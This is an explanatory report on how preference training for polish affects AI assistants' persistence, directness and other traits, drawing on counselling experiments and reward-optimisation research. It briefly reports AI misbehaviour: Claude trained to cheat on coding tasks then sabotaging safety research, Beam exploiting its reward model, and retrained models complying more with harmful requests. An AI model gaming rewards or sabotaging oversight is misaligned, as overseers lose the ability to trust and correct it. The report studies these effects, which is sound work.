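# Does training an AI assistant to be polished weaken its other conversational traits?

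## What is assistant training, and which traits might it disturb?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models, programs that learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Prediction alone does not make a useful conversation partner, so developers give the model further training, called assistant training or post-training, that rewards replies people find helpful, clear and pleasant. This tends to produce a fluent, courteous, well-organised and agreeable manner, which this report calls polish.

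A conversation can also need the assistant to challenge what someone says. *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) reports a small example from counselling. A client discussing their drinking explains that they don't chug beers one after another, but have five or six over a whole evening. A language model acting as the counsellor replied that five or six can still be binge drinking, and asked how the client felt about that. A copy of the same model, given extra training to avoid confrontational replies, told the client that this was a good point and that the way they drink matters, not the total.

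The later reply is more agreeable, but it drops the reason for the session. It has lost persistence, the trait of keeping a conversation on its goal when the other person resists or drifts. It is arguably less direct too, since it also drops a plain correction.

It is harder to say whether assistant training has drawbacks of this kind in general. No single study seems to have measured all the relevant traits in one model before and after assistant training, so any answer has to combine evidence on separate traits from different models, using different measures.

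### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model that has been trained only to predict text. Given a question, it continues the text as web pages and books tend to, so it may answer the question or add more questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) noted in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next word on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. InstructGPT, the model they trained to address this mismatch, was a forerunner of ChatGPT, and most later training methods are variations on theirs.

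In supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of assistant training, about 40 contractors wrote good replies to a set of about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. The next stage, preference optimisation, relies on people finding it easier to choose the better of two replies than to write a good one. In its original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labellers compared the model's replies to about 33,000 prompts, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to score replies by predicting the labellers' choices. The assistant then generated new replies, and the training algorithm adjusted it to make high-scoring replies more likely. Training usually also includes a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained version, because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was trained on.

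Some version of this training is now standard because people prefer the models it produces. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, the base model of the same size, about 85% of the time. They also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 when InstructGPT had less than a hundredth as many parameters.

Current pipelines are larger and rely less on people. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its non-reasoning assistant was trained by imitation on about 2.2 million prompts and by preference optimisation on about 260,000. The team made many of the preference pairs without judging the replies, by taking a large model's reply as the good one and a very small model's reply as the bad one. The last stage used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the learned reward model with a fixed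 rule that checks the answer (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). People still set the target in some places. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI collected fresh human ratings every two weeks while training its Beam model, and used them to recalibrate an automatic judge that supplied the reward for open-ended conversation.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) summarises an influential view that all these stages add little knowledge and mostly teach format and style. If so, when a trait fades in training, the model's temperament (what it does by default) may have changed more than its capability (what it can do when suitably instructed).

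### The loss that does the work

RLHF is fiddly, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, trains the assistant directly on pairs of replies by minimising this quantity:

$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{R(y_w)}{R(y_l)}\Big)\Big], \qquad \text{where } R(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)
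$$

- x is the prompt, or the conversation so far. The preferred reply is y_w (w for "win") and the rejected one is y_l (l for "lose"). D is the collection of such triples, and E means the average over it.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to reply y, and θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the imitation-trained one.
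- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β is a positive number that sets how closely training holds the model to its starting point.

The ratio of those two probabilities, R(y), is the factor by which training has raised or lowered the probability of the reply y. The loss falls when R rises for the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

A smaller β leads training to move the model further from where it began. At the start, R equals 1 for both replies, the logistic function returns 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one. The loss falls to 0.41 if β is 0.5, but only to 0.66 if β is 0.05. With the smaller β, the loss can still fall a lot, so the model changes a great deal before the loss flattens out. Chen and colleagues trained counsellors at both settings.

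The formula has no separate terms for courtesy, accuracy or persistence. It uses the whole difference between two pieces of text, so training reinforces whatever regularly distinguishes preferred replies from rejected ones, wanted or not. Length is a familiar example. Ettinger and colleagues found that the preferred replies in their data were much longer than the rejected ones, and that models often learn to write longer replies along with the intended behavior. They therefore capped the length difference at 100 tokens (words or parts of words) for the chat data.

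### The traits, and how each one shows

| Trait | Meaning | One observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | A fluent, courteous, well-organised and agreeable manner | The reply thanks the user for the question and sets out its answer under neat headings |
| Persistence | Keeping a conversation on its goal when the other person resists or drifts | After a brush-off, the next reply still contains words about the goal |
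| Directness | Stating a judgement or correction plainly, without hedging it away | The verdict comes early, and no later clause takes it back |
| Tone | The attitude a reply conveys, such as warm, neutral or cold, apart from its content | The same bad news comes with or without an expression of sympathy |
| Professionalism | Conduct that fits a working role | An interviewer's question does not suggest the answer |
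| Coverage | The share of the relevant matter that a reply or conversation deals with | A message contains four questions and the reply answers all four |
| Adaptivity | Changing what one says next in response to what the other person has said or shown | A follow-up question picks up a detail from the last answer |

Some of these traits are similar. Polish is a set of manners, while tone is a single attitude, so a rejection letter can be highly polished and quite cold. Persistence is easy to confuse with pushiness, but a gentle reply can earn full marks on Chen and colleagues' persistence scale, which runs from 0, where the reply abandons the goal, to 3, where it keeps pursuing the goal and opens a next step. To make the scale reliable, they had to require the scorer to quote the words that keep the topic going. The beer reply fell only from 3 to 2, so it became less persistent but did not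 abandon the goal. Ouyang and colleagues reported an early example of lost directness when they listed long hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's remaining faults.

Coverage means different things for a single answer and for an interview. Reflection AI defines an answer's coverage as whether it addresses all relevant parts of the request in enough depth. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a test environment for AI interviewers, defines an interview's coverage as the proportion of subtopics in the interview guide that the participant's answers address. The interviewer's coverage therefore depends on what the participant says. Learning to give thorough replies does not by itself teach a model to draw thorough answers from someone else, and when the interview has a time limit, the model's own thoroughness may even get in the way.

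Professionalism is the least thoroughly measured trait. The closest measure in Ivey and colleagues' scheme is a count of leading questions, meaning utterances that suggest a desired answer, embed an assumption or steer the participant. This covers only one kind of professional lapse, and only in interviewing. They measure adaptivity more directly, scoring from 1 to 4 how well the interviewer fits its questions to the participant's responses.

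Human raters scored Beam on nine attributes, including coverage, focus, clarity and tone, but did not score persistence or directness as separate attributes. The helpfulness reward judged only the reply to a user's opening message, so it could not measure persistence, although other parts of Beam's training ran over many turns. The raters' scores also largely rose and fell together. Reflection AI found one dominant "quality" factor, which correlated at 0.95 with overall preference. With such ratings, a modest loss in an unlisted trait would be easy to miss.

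### LLM judges and win rates

Most measurements in this field come from LLM judges, language models that researchers prompt to score or compare other models' replies against given criteria. Judges are cheap and fast, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work in which strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three judges agreed with people only about 70% of the time but with each other about 80%, which suggests that the judges share some preferences that people don't.

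Some AI judges prefer polished formatting even when the content is the same. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of replies with identical content, one formatted with markdown (headings, bullets, bold type) and one in plain prose. The bias score is the share of choices for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one, so zero means no preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68 and Llama 3.3 0.40; only GPT-4o, at 0.10, came close to zero. Two human annotators, on a sample of 30 pairs, chose the formatted version just 57% of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may differ. But if a judge favours polish for its own sake, asking it only which reply is better is a poor way to detect whether polish harms other traits.

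Chen and colleagues show a judge two replies to the same client, in random order and without saying which model wrote which. The judge compares them on one trait at a time, for example by choosing which reply better sticks to the session's goal. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, counting each tie as half a win, so 0.5 means the two models are even. Across three training runs of the kind that produced the beer reply, the trained model won 136 comparisons on persistence, tied 69 and lost 221, for a win rate of (136 + 34.5) / 426, or 0.40.

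Comparing two replies directly can reveal differences that absolute scores can miss. The original model already averaged 2.92 out of 3 for persistence, which left little room on the scale to show a difference. But a win rate measures how often one reply is better, not by how much, and ties pull it towards 0.5. In another of the team's runs, 17 wins, 89 ties and 36 losses gave a win rate of 0.43, even though the trained model lost about twice as often as it won.

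### Three claims that need different evidence

People arguing about whether polish weakens other traits tend to mix up three claims: that two traits differ between models, that training for one trait lowers another, and that no available training can raise both.

A difference between models is the easiest to show, because it only requires scoring both models on the same prompts. Before doing any training, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B confronted resisting clients in 60% of its replies and Llama-3.1-8B in 24%. The difference is real, but we can't tell from it what caused it, because the two models come from different companies with different data and training.

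The claim that training for one trait lowers another is causal, so testing it requires copies of one model, training that differs in a single respect, and several repeats, since chance variation between runs can look like an effect. The counselling study comes close to this standard. Its preference sets draw on the same pool of good replies and differ in whether the rejected reply is too confrontational or too ready to give in. For the confrontation case, the team ran three models three times each. The study's main limit is that what Chen and colleagues call the "base" is in each case a finished assistant, so their result concerns a further round of preference optimisation, not the step from base model to assistant.

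Ouyang and colleagues compared an assistant with its base model, GPT-3. After RLHF, the assistant did worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and they called this loss an "alignment tax". These tests measure language skills, not conversational traits. Developers' informal observations provide weaker evidence of side effects. Reflection AI trained Beam on tasks that required it to ask the user follow-up questions, then saw it ask needless ones in ordinary conversation. The habit plausibly carried over from the training tasks, but there was no matched control.

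The claim that no available training can raise both traits is much stronger. Supporting it requires mapping the trade-off frontier, the set of models on which none of the methods tried improves one trait without lowering another, and those methods must include good ones. A single counterexample would refute the claim, and apparent frontiers have moved before. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced their alignment tax by mixing some ordinary text prediction back into the training, without lowering labellers' preferences for the model. Ettinger and colleagues accepted lower benchmark scores after preference optimisation to get shorter, more usable replies, but after reinforcement learning the model with shorter replies also performed better.

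In the counselling study, Chen and colleagues trained a model with five mixtures of rejected replies and found that persistence fell steadily across them as attunement rose. Attunement is their word for respecting the client's autonomy and responding to what the client actually said. When they instead left the original model untrained and added a one-sentence instruction to its prompt, attunement reached a win rate of 0.81, well above the 0.61 achieved by training, while persistence was 0.45, statistically indistinguishable from parity. So increasing attunement does not have to reduce persistence much, at least in that model. But this result came from prompting, and persistence did not improve, so it remains open whether better training could raise both.

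## Why would rewarding one conversational quality lower another?

The simplest expectation is that a trait stays the same if training neither rewards nor penalises it. Reflection AI built this idea into a formula for forecasting how habits spread during reinforcement learning. Under the formula, a habit becomes more common if replies that show it earn more reward than the alternatives, becomes rarer if they earn less, and keeps its starting frequency if it makes no difference to the reward. So when a model loses persistence or directness and nobody set out to penalise either, something must have linked the lost trait to the reward.

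There are three main possible explanations. The reward may penalise wording that good and bad replies share. It may combine many qualities into a single score, so that a gain in one can offset a loss in another. Or training may select a character whose traits tend to occur together. All three could operate at once, but they predict different patterns of loss.

### Wording that good and bad replies share

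In RLHF, the training algorithm looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's reply probabilities have moved from their starting values. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution to this problem, which earlier researchers had already derived:

$$
\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)
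$$

- π*(y | x) is the probability that the ideal trained model gives to reply y after prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the starting model's probability.
- r(x, y) is the reward for that reply.
- Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all replies to x add up to 1.

A reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). Because the probabilities must sum to one, only differences in reward matter. A reply with a reward of zero becomes more likely if the other replies have negative rewards.

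In an invented example, a counselling client says they would rather not talk about their drinking today. The model can reply in three ways. A harsh push tells the client to face the problem. A gentle push agrees to slow down but asks what would make the subject worth coming back to. A soft drift asks about the weekend instead. The people who compared replies disliked only the harsh push, but the reward model learned to penalize any wording that returns to the drinking, so the gentle push gets half the harsh push's penalty.

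| Reply | Reward | Probability before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh push | −1 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Gentle push | −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Soft drift | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| All pushing | | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

At β = 0.5, the soft drift more than doubles, although nobody praised it. The share of replies that return to the drinking falls from 75% to 44%. At β = 1, which holds the model closer to its starting point, that share falls only to 60%.

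Most of this loss occurs because the reward model doesn't distinguish between the two pushes. If the gentle push had a reward of 0, like the drift, pushing at β = 0.5 would fall only to 0.64, and the gentle push would rise to 0.57. If the gentle push had a reward of +0.5, pushing would rise to 0.82, almost all of it gentle. If this explanation is right, the loss should grow as β shrinks, and training pairs that separate the unwanted behaviour from similar but useful behaviour should remove it.

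It also predicts that penalising a rare fault will do little. In Reflection AI's formula, a habit's log-odds change at a rate proportional to g × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of replies that show the habit and g is the habit's reward advantage or disadvantage. For the same g, a habit found in half of all replies changes almost nine times as fast as one found in 3%. Reflection AI correctly forecast whether particular bad habits would grow or shrink under different rewards, using measurements taken before reinforcement learning began. The counselling experiment fits both predictions, since Chen and colleagues saw persistence fall further at smaller β and almost no change when they penalised a fault their models rarely showed.

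Real training only roughly reaches the ideal end point that the formula describes. Each training step adjusts weights that the model uses for all its replies, so a step aimed at one reply also changes the probability of others. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment with 64 prompts in which a single DPO step on one pair also raised the probability of close paraphrases of the preferred reply, but hardly changed the probability of unrelated replies. A step that makes a rejected reply less likely should also make its paraphrases less likely.

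Training can also make the preferred reply less likely. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and the rejected reply, so it can fall while both become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it by giving a model a statement, asking whether it agreed, and training it on that one prompt to prefer one single-word answer to another. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

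The model represents "No" and "Never" so similarly that training that makes one less likely also makes the other less likely. The training then strengthens only what distinguishes the two words, which can favor a word with the opposite meaning. The same thing happened on a realistic task when Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two replies were most alike, as measured by the model's internal activity, prevented the drop.

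Preferring a tactful correction to a blunt one creates this kind of pair, because both replies correct the user and share much of their wording. Training could therefore make both less likely and make replies that don't correct the user more likely. This is an extrapolation, since these experiments concerned agreement and refusal, not tact. If it holds, a preference between two direct replies could reduce directness even if every label in the data was right.

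### Training past the useful point

A reward model is a stand-in for what people want, and it makes mistakes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the stand-in reward lowers the true one. It is hard to observe when the true reward is human judgement, which is too expensive to collect at every step. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around this by letting a "gold" reward model play the part of the human labellers. They trained a second reward model on its labels, optimised a language model against the second one, and checked the results with the first. The gold score rose, peaked and then declined. For reinforcement learning it followed this curve:

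$$
R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)
$$

- R is the gain in the true score.
- d is the square root of the KL divergence, so it measures how far training has moved the model.
- a and b are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and of its training set.

The true score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for instance, it peaks at a distance of about 2.7 and falls back to its starting value by about 7.4. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's preferences are used as the true score.

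A stronger KL penalty may not help. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the penalty raised the stand-in score a model could reach at a given distance, but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. Raising the penalty may therefore have much the same effect as stopping training earlier.

Reflection AI ran into over-optimisation while training its Beam model. Under the first recipe, Beam's score in an automated conversation contest peaked early, then collapsed as the model learned to exploit its reward model. With a second recipe, which used stronger judges and better replies to compete against, the score levelled off early. With the final recipe, which also closed the loopholes the team had found, the score kept rising throughout training. The extra gain was real, because human raters preferred Beam to another model, GLM-5.2, in 56.3% of comparisons, close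 to the 56.5% predicted from the contest.

The timing of a loss therefore helps identify its cause. If persistence holds up for most of training and then drops together with the quality people care about, over-optimisation is the likely cause, and an earlier checkpoint would be better on both. If persistence falls from the first steps while preference ratings are still rising, stopping early would limit the loss of persistence but also the gain in ratings.

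### One score for many qualities

Even an accurate reward has to reduce a reply to one number. The standard way to do that is a weighted sum, which *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) writes as

$$
J_w(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_i(x,y)\big] - f(\pi)
$$

- π is the model, and J_w(π) is the total that training tries to maximise.
- r_i scores reply y to prompt x on quality number i, out of d qualities, and E is the average over prompts and over the model's replies.
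- w_i is the weight on that quality. The weights are zero or more and add up to 1.
- f(π) is a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) explains that, without the penalty and with every weight positive, the model that maximises the sum cannot improve on one quality without losing on another. If it could, the improved model would have a higher sum. The models that cannot gain on one quality without losing on another make up the trade-off frontier, also called the Pareto front. Changing the weights moves training to a different point on this frontier.

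In an invented example, reply A scores 0.9 for polish and 0.4 for persistence, and reply B scores 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. With equal weights, B has the higher total, 0.70 to 0.65. With weights of 0.7 on polish and 0.3 on persistence, A does, 0.75 to 0.66. Training on the second set of weights would therefore reduce persistence, even if no one thought persistence was bad.

But if the model can also write a reply C, with 0.9 for polish and 0.8 for persistence, C scores highest under any positive weights and there is no trade-off. The weighted sum forces a sacrifice only when the model can't write a reply like C or training never finds one. If persistence has a weight of zero, A and C tie at 0.9. Training then has no reason to prefer C, so the model may lose persistence that it could have kept without losing polish. We can infer little from such a loss about whether the two qualities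 conflict, and adding the missing quality to the score should reverse it easily.

Training with fixed weights can also miss a good compromise. Suppose three models score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on polish and persistence. Neither extreme model beats the balanced one on both qualities. But if the weights sum to 1, the balanced model's weighted score is always 0.45, and at least one of the extremes always scores 0.5 or more. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) cites this known limit as a reason to adjust the weights during training.

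Most developers never write such weights down. When people choose the better of two replies, the weights are implicit in their choices, and Reflection AI found that they change. Its raters scored nine attributes: coverage, focus, clarity, tone, safety, correctness, constraint following, intent understanding and proactivity. For early, weaker versions of Beam, coverage had the largest influence on which reply people preferred. For later, stronger versions, coverage mattered less and focus, meaning the absence of tangents, filler and repetition, mattered more.

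People probably judged replies by completeness at first because early replies left things out. Once nearly every reply was complete, the differences were in how much padding each one had. A reward with its weights fixed at the early stage would have kept rewarding coverage after people had started to want focus. Regularly recalibrating the weights guards against this. The reward model also favoured longer answers, so Reflection AI subtracted a penalty for length.

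Reflection AI's fix for Beam's needless follow-up questions shows how hard it can be to change one habit without affecting others. The team added two automatic graders to the helpfulness reward. One penalised unnecessary content, including follow-up questions, and the other penalised withholding content, such as by asking for clarification when the model should have answered. The needless questions became rarer. But useful questions look much like needless ones, so an inaccurate grader would also have discouraged the questions that adaptivity depends on. To guard against such errors, the team weighted each type of penalty by how often it agreed with human labels.

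### Traits that come as a set

The third explanation is that the model infers a character from its training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic argue that a base model learns to imitate a huge range of characters, because predicting text requires predicting the people who write it and appear in it. Assistant training then picks out and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about that character, so learning to give a certain reply makes the model act more like the sort of person who would give it, even in other situations.

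If this is right, a model rewarded for never contradicting an upset client may take on a more deferential character generally and also give way on facts, deadlines or the terms of a refund. Losses could then appear in conversations nothing like the training data, whereas the shared-wording explanation predicts them mainly where the wording or the situation is similar.

Some of the best evidence comes from experiments on bad behaviour. Anthropic's summary *The persona selection model* reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Explicitly asking for the cheating during training removed this effect. The cheating was much the same in both cases, but cheating on request doesn't suggest a malicious character. That result would be hard to explain by the wording of the replies alone.

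Marks and colleagues also draw on studies of models' internal activity. One study found a direction in that activity that tracks how assistant-like a model currently is. The Assistant lies close to helpful, professional human characters along this direction, which already exists in base models. If the Assistant resembles these characters, assistant training might strengthen some professional virtues instead of weakening them.

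This points to a weakness in using the theory to make predictions. Someone who declines to argue with a resistant client could be a pushover or a skilled counsellor, and the skilled counsellor is very persistent. Unless we know which of them the model's character resembles, we can't say whether persistence should fall or rise. It is also unclear how unified that character is. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a view on which assistant training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers. On that view, the Assistant could take a trait from one speaker without the rest of that speaker's personality.

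Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains. They cite studies in which further training created some internal features that the base model lacked, though in one measurement these made up less than 1% of the total. They also expect that much longer post-training could make models less character-like.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They chose 24 traits, including agreeableness, sycophancy, certainty and care for the user, and raised one at a time in three models. To raise a trait, they used an instruction in the prompt, worked examples in the prompt, imitation training on 50 sample replies, or reinforcement learning. An LLM judge then scored the altered model on all 24 traits. The untargeted traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the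 targeted one.

If a model's traits are correlated as they are in people, correlations from personality research should predict these side effects. They did so only weakly. After imitation training, the rank correlation between predicted and observed side effects was 0.32, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. Some results were the opposite of what the correlations predicted. Training for cooperation made the models less agreeable, less caring towards the user and more willing to carry out harmful requests.

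The traits did form three clusters that recurred in all three models. Agreeableness clustered with care for the user, while sycophancy clustered with narcissism and power-seeking. This is mildly encouraging for polish, because it suggests that a considerate manner can be separated from flattery in these models. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is "directionally correct" but far from a complete account.

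Hunter and colleagues also found a side effect that had little to do with the trait they were training. The average change in a trait across all the other training runs predicted its change in a new run with a correlation of 0.58, much better than human psychology did. In Qwen3.5-9B, this drift was back towards the base model, and among other changes the model showed less care for the user. Almost any extra training, it seems, can undo some of the effects of assistant training. A study that finds a trait weaker after giving a finished assistant more training therefore needs a comparison copy trained on neutral material. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once, on short training sets, so the size of the drift in a full-scale pipeline is unknown.

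### What happens when you only ask for a style

Researchers can look for linked traits with fewer resources by asking a model for one style and seeing what else changes. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 127 research papers on conversational agents and identified the 12 style words that the papers' prompts used most, such as concise, expert, helpful, friendly, polite and efficient. They then gave GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B the opening messages of 200 conversations, half of them task-oriented and half everyday chat. Each model replied both with a style instruction, such as to be concise, and without one.

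Qwen3-8B also judged the replies, comparing the styled one with the neutral one on each of the 12 qualities. This gave 144 win rates, one for each pair of requested style and judged quality, where 50% again means parity.

Asking for a style usually produced it, but also changed other qualities. Replies written to be concise won only 25.6% of comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. The effect between two qualities often depended on which one was requested. Asking for expertise made replies seem more efficient (66.0%), while asking for efficiency made them seem less expert. Impartial replies seemed less empathetic (40.1%), but empathetic ones seemed more impartial (57.6%). These pairs can't be opposite ends of a single scale, because raising either quality would then lower the other.

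Reply length explains part of the pattern. Requests to be engaging or outgoing made replies longer, requests to be concise or efficient made them shorter, and the judge tended to rate longer replies as friendlier and more empathetic. The concise replies may have contained less expertise, or the judge may have underrated their expertise because they were short.

Cho and colleagues next chose five pairs in which requesting one quality had weakened another, and tried two ways to restore the weakened quality. The first was to name both qualities in the prompt. The second was activation steering, in which they recorded how the model's internal activity differed between prompts with and without the weakened quality, then added that difference while the model wrote its reply. Each cell below gives three win rates against the neutral reply: with the original request alone, with both qualities in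 the prompt, and with steering.

| Requested quality → weakened quality | Model | Win rate on requested quality | Win rate on weakened quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise → expert | Llama-3-8B | 0.81 / 0.48 / 0.37 | 0.28 / 0.71 / 0.66 |
| Efficient → helpful | Llama-3-8B | 0.53 / 0.39 / 0.32 | 0.29 / 0.95 / 0.94 |
| Curious → empathetic | Llama-3-8B | 0.82 / 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.44 / 0.88 / 0.82 |
| Engaging → impartial | Qwen3-8B | 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.30 / 0.48 / 0.47 |
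| Polite → efficient | Qwen3-8B | 0.70 / 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.44 / 0.64 / 0.46 |

Both remedies raised the weakened quality in every pair. They also undid much or all of the original effect of the two requests that shorten replies, concise and efficient. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that styles are deeply entangled. The other three pairs support a milder reading. When asked to be both polite and efficient, Qwen3-8B was more efficient than the neutral version and more polite than when asked only to be polite. The request for politeness had made it somewhat less efficient only because nobody had asked for efficiency, much as a quality with zero weight can disappear from a reward.

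Results from prompting give some evidence of what training would do, because Marks and colleagues cite work in which prompts and training changed a model's personality through the same internal directions. But a prompt and a training run give the model different information. The instruction "be concise" makes a finished assistant act on everything it associates with that word. Preference training supplies pairs of replies or scores without naming the quality, and the side effects depend on what else separates the higher-rated replies from the lower-rated ones in that data. Training also changes the model's weights, so the side effect persists in conversations where nobody has asked for the style.

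Hunter and colleagues compared the side effects of prompting a model for a trait with those of training it for the same trait. The side effects of prompting correlated at 0.58 with those of imitation training and at 0.52 with those of reinforcement learning. The two training methods correlated at only 0.42 with each other, while the effects of imitation training on one model correlated at 0.71 with its effects on another. Prompting is therefore a reasonable hint about where to look for side effects of training, but it can show some that training doesn't produce and miss some that it does.

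## Does training a model not to push make it give up too soon?

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling for people who are unsure about changing a habit such as drinking or smoking. Clients often defend the habit, and the counsellor should then "roll with resistance" by reflecting the client's view, leaving the decision to them, and keeping the possibility of change open. Counsellors can fail at this by confronting the client with arguments, warnings or lectures, or by capitulating and dropping the subject to keep the client comfortable. Chen and colleagues used this setting to test whether training a model against one of these faults pushes it into the other.

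### Four kinds of reply

They score each reply from 0 to 3 on persistence and on attunement. A reply gets 0 for attunement if it opposes the client, 1 if it offers only generic sympathy, and 2 if it accurately reflects the client's position. It gets 3 if it also picks up the feeling behind that position or stresses the client's freedom to choose. Treating 2 or more as high on either scale gives four kinds of reply:

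| | High attunement | Low attunement |
|---|---|---|
| **High persistence** | Rolling with resistance | Confrontation |
| **Low persistence** | Capitulation | Collapse |

Each training pair contains a good reply and a rejected one that either confronts the client or capitulates. In one confrontation pair, the good reply tells a client that not knowing where to begin makes sense, and asks what feels most important right now. The rejected reply blames the client's drinking for all their other problems and tells them to set a quit date. Both replies score 3 for persistence, but the rejected one scores 0 for attunement. In a capitulation pair, the good reply tells a client attached to a morning coffee ritual that the ritual is about more than caffeine. The rejected reply suggests leaving alone something that brings so much joy, and it scores 3 for attunement and 0 for persistence.

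The client lines come from AnnoMI, a public collection of 133 counselling demonstrations that experts labelled. Chen and colleagues found 452 moments when a client defended the status quo and set aside 142 of them, on separate topics, for testing.

### What happened to persistence

The first three columns of figures below show shares of each model's sampled replies before the new training. The last two show each model's win rates against its original version after training to avoid confrontation, averaged over three runs.

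| Model | Rolls with resistance | Confronts | Capitulates | Persistence after training | Attunement after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 35% | 8.5% | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 60% | 3% | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 24% | 7% | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Persistence fell in all nine runs. Excluding ties, the judge thought the original model kept the goal alive better than the trained model in 62% to 65% of comparisons. Attunement rose significantly in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but not in Qwen2.5-7B, which had confronted clients most often and so had the most to gain. Persistence fell by about the same amount in all three models, although they had confronted clients at very different rates.

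The models changed their wording in different ways. In Qwen3-8B, the share of replies containing directive phrases such as "you should" or "have you considered" fell from 31% to 22%, while concessions such as "that's okay" barely increased. Llama-3.1-8B instead used more reflections such as "it sounds like", and its replies became 13% shorter.

Some of these changes were improvements. When a student said their habit was normal at university, the original Qwen3-8B asked whether they had thought about their health, relationships and schoolwork. The trained version said it was fine not to be concerned, but good that they were talking about it. That reply scored 3 for attunement, while the original's scored 1. But in the exchange about five or six beers, the trained version simply accepted the client's defence of their drinking. *MIThinker* (2026) reproduces the professional marking scheme for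 motivational interviewing, which gives clinicians its lowest mark for handling a client's arguments against changing if they consistently encourage those arguments.

However, the trained model still rarely gave up outright. When each version of Qwen3-8B gave its most likely reply to every test client, the average persistence score was 2.92 out of 3 both before and after training. The share of replies that rolled with resistance was 85% before and 86% after. The trained model mostly kept the goal in the conversation but pursued it less firmly.

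### Mixing the two faults, and loosening the leash

Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on pairs that mixed the two faults in different proportions.

| Share of rejected replies that confront | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence win rate | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Attunement win rate | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The last column pools three runs, and each of the others comes from one run with a margin of error of about 0.08. Neighbouring columns are therefore statistically indistinguishable, but the overall trend is clear.

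Chen and colleagues conclude that training needs a signal against both faults. The 50% mixture included such a signal, but the model still lost persistence. A better signal against capitulation might work, but this experiment gives no direct evidence that it would.

They also varied β, the setting that holds the model close to its starting point. At 0.5, the value used for the results so far, persistence was 0.40 and attunement 0.61. At 0.05, persistence fell to 0.26 and attunement rose to 0.73. The low setting had only one run, but that run lost 101 of 142 comparisons on persistence and won 33, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The evidence that persistence changes smoothly with β is weaker, because persistence at 0.3 was 0.38, the same as in the matching run at 0.5.

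### Why penalising capitulation did so little

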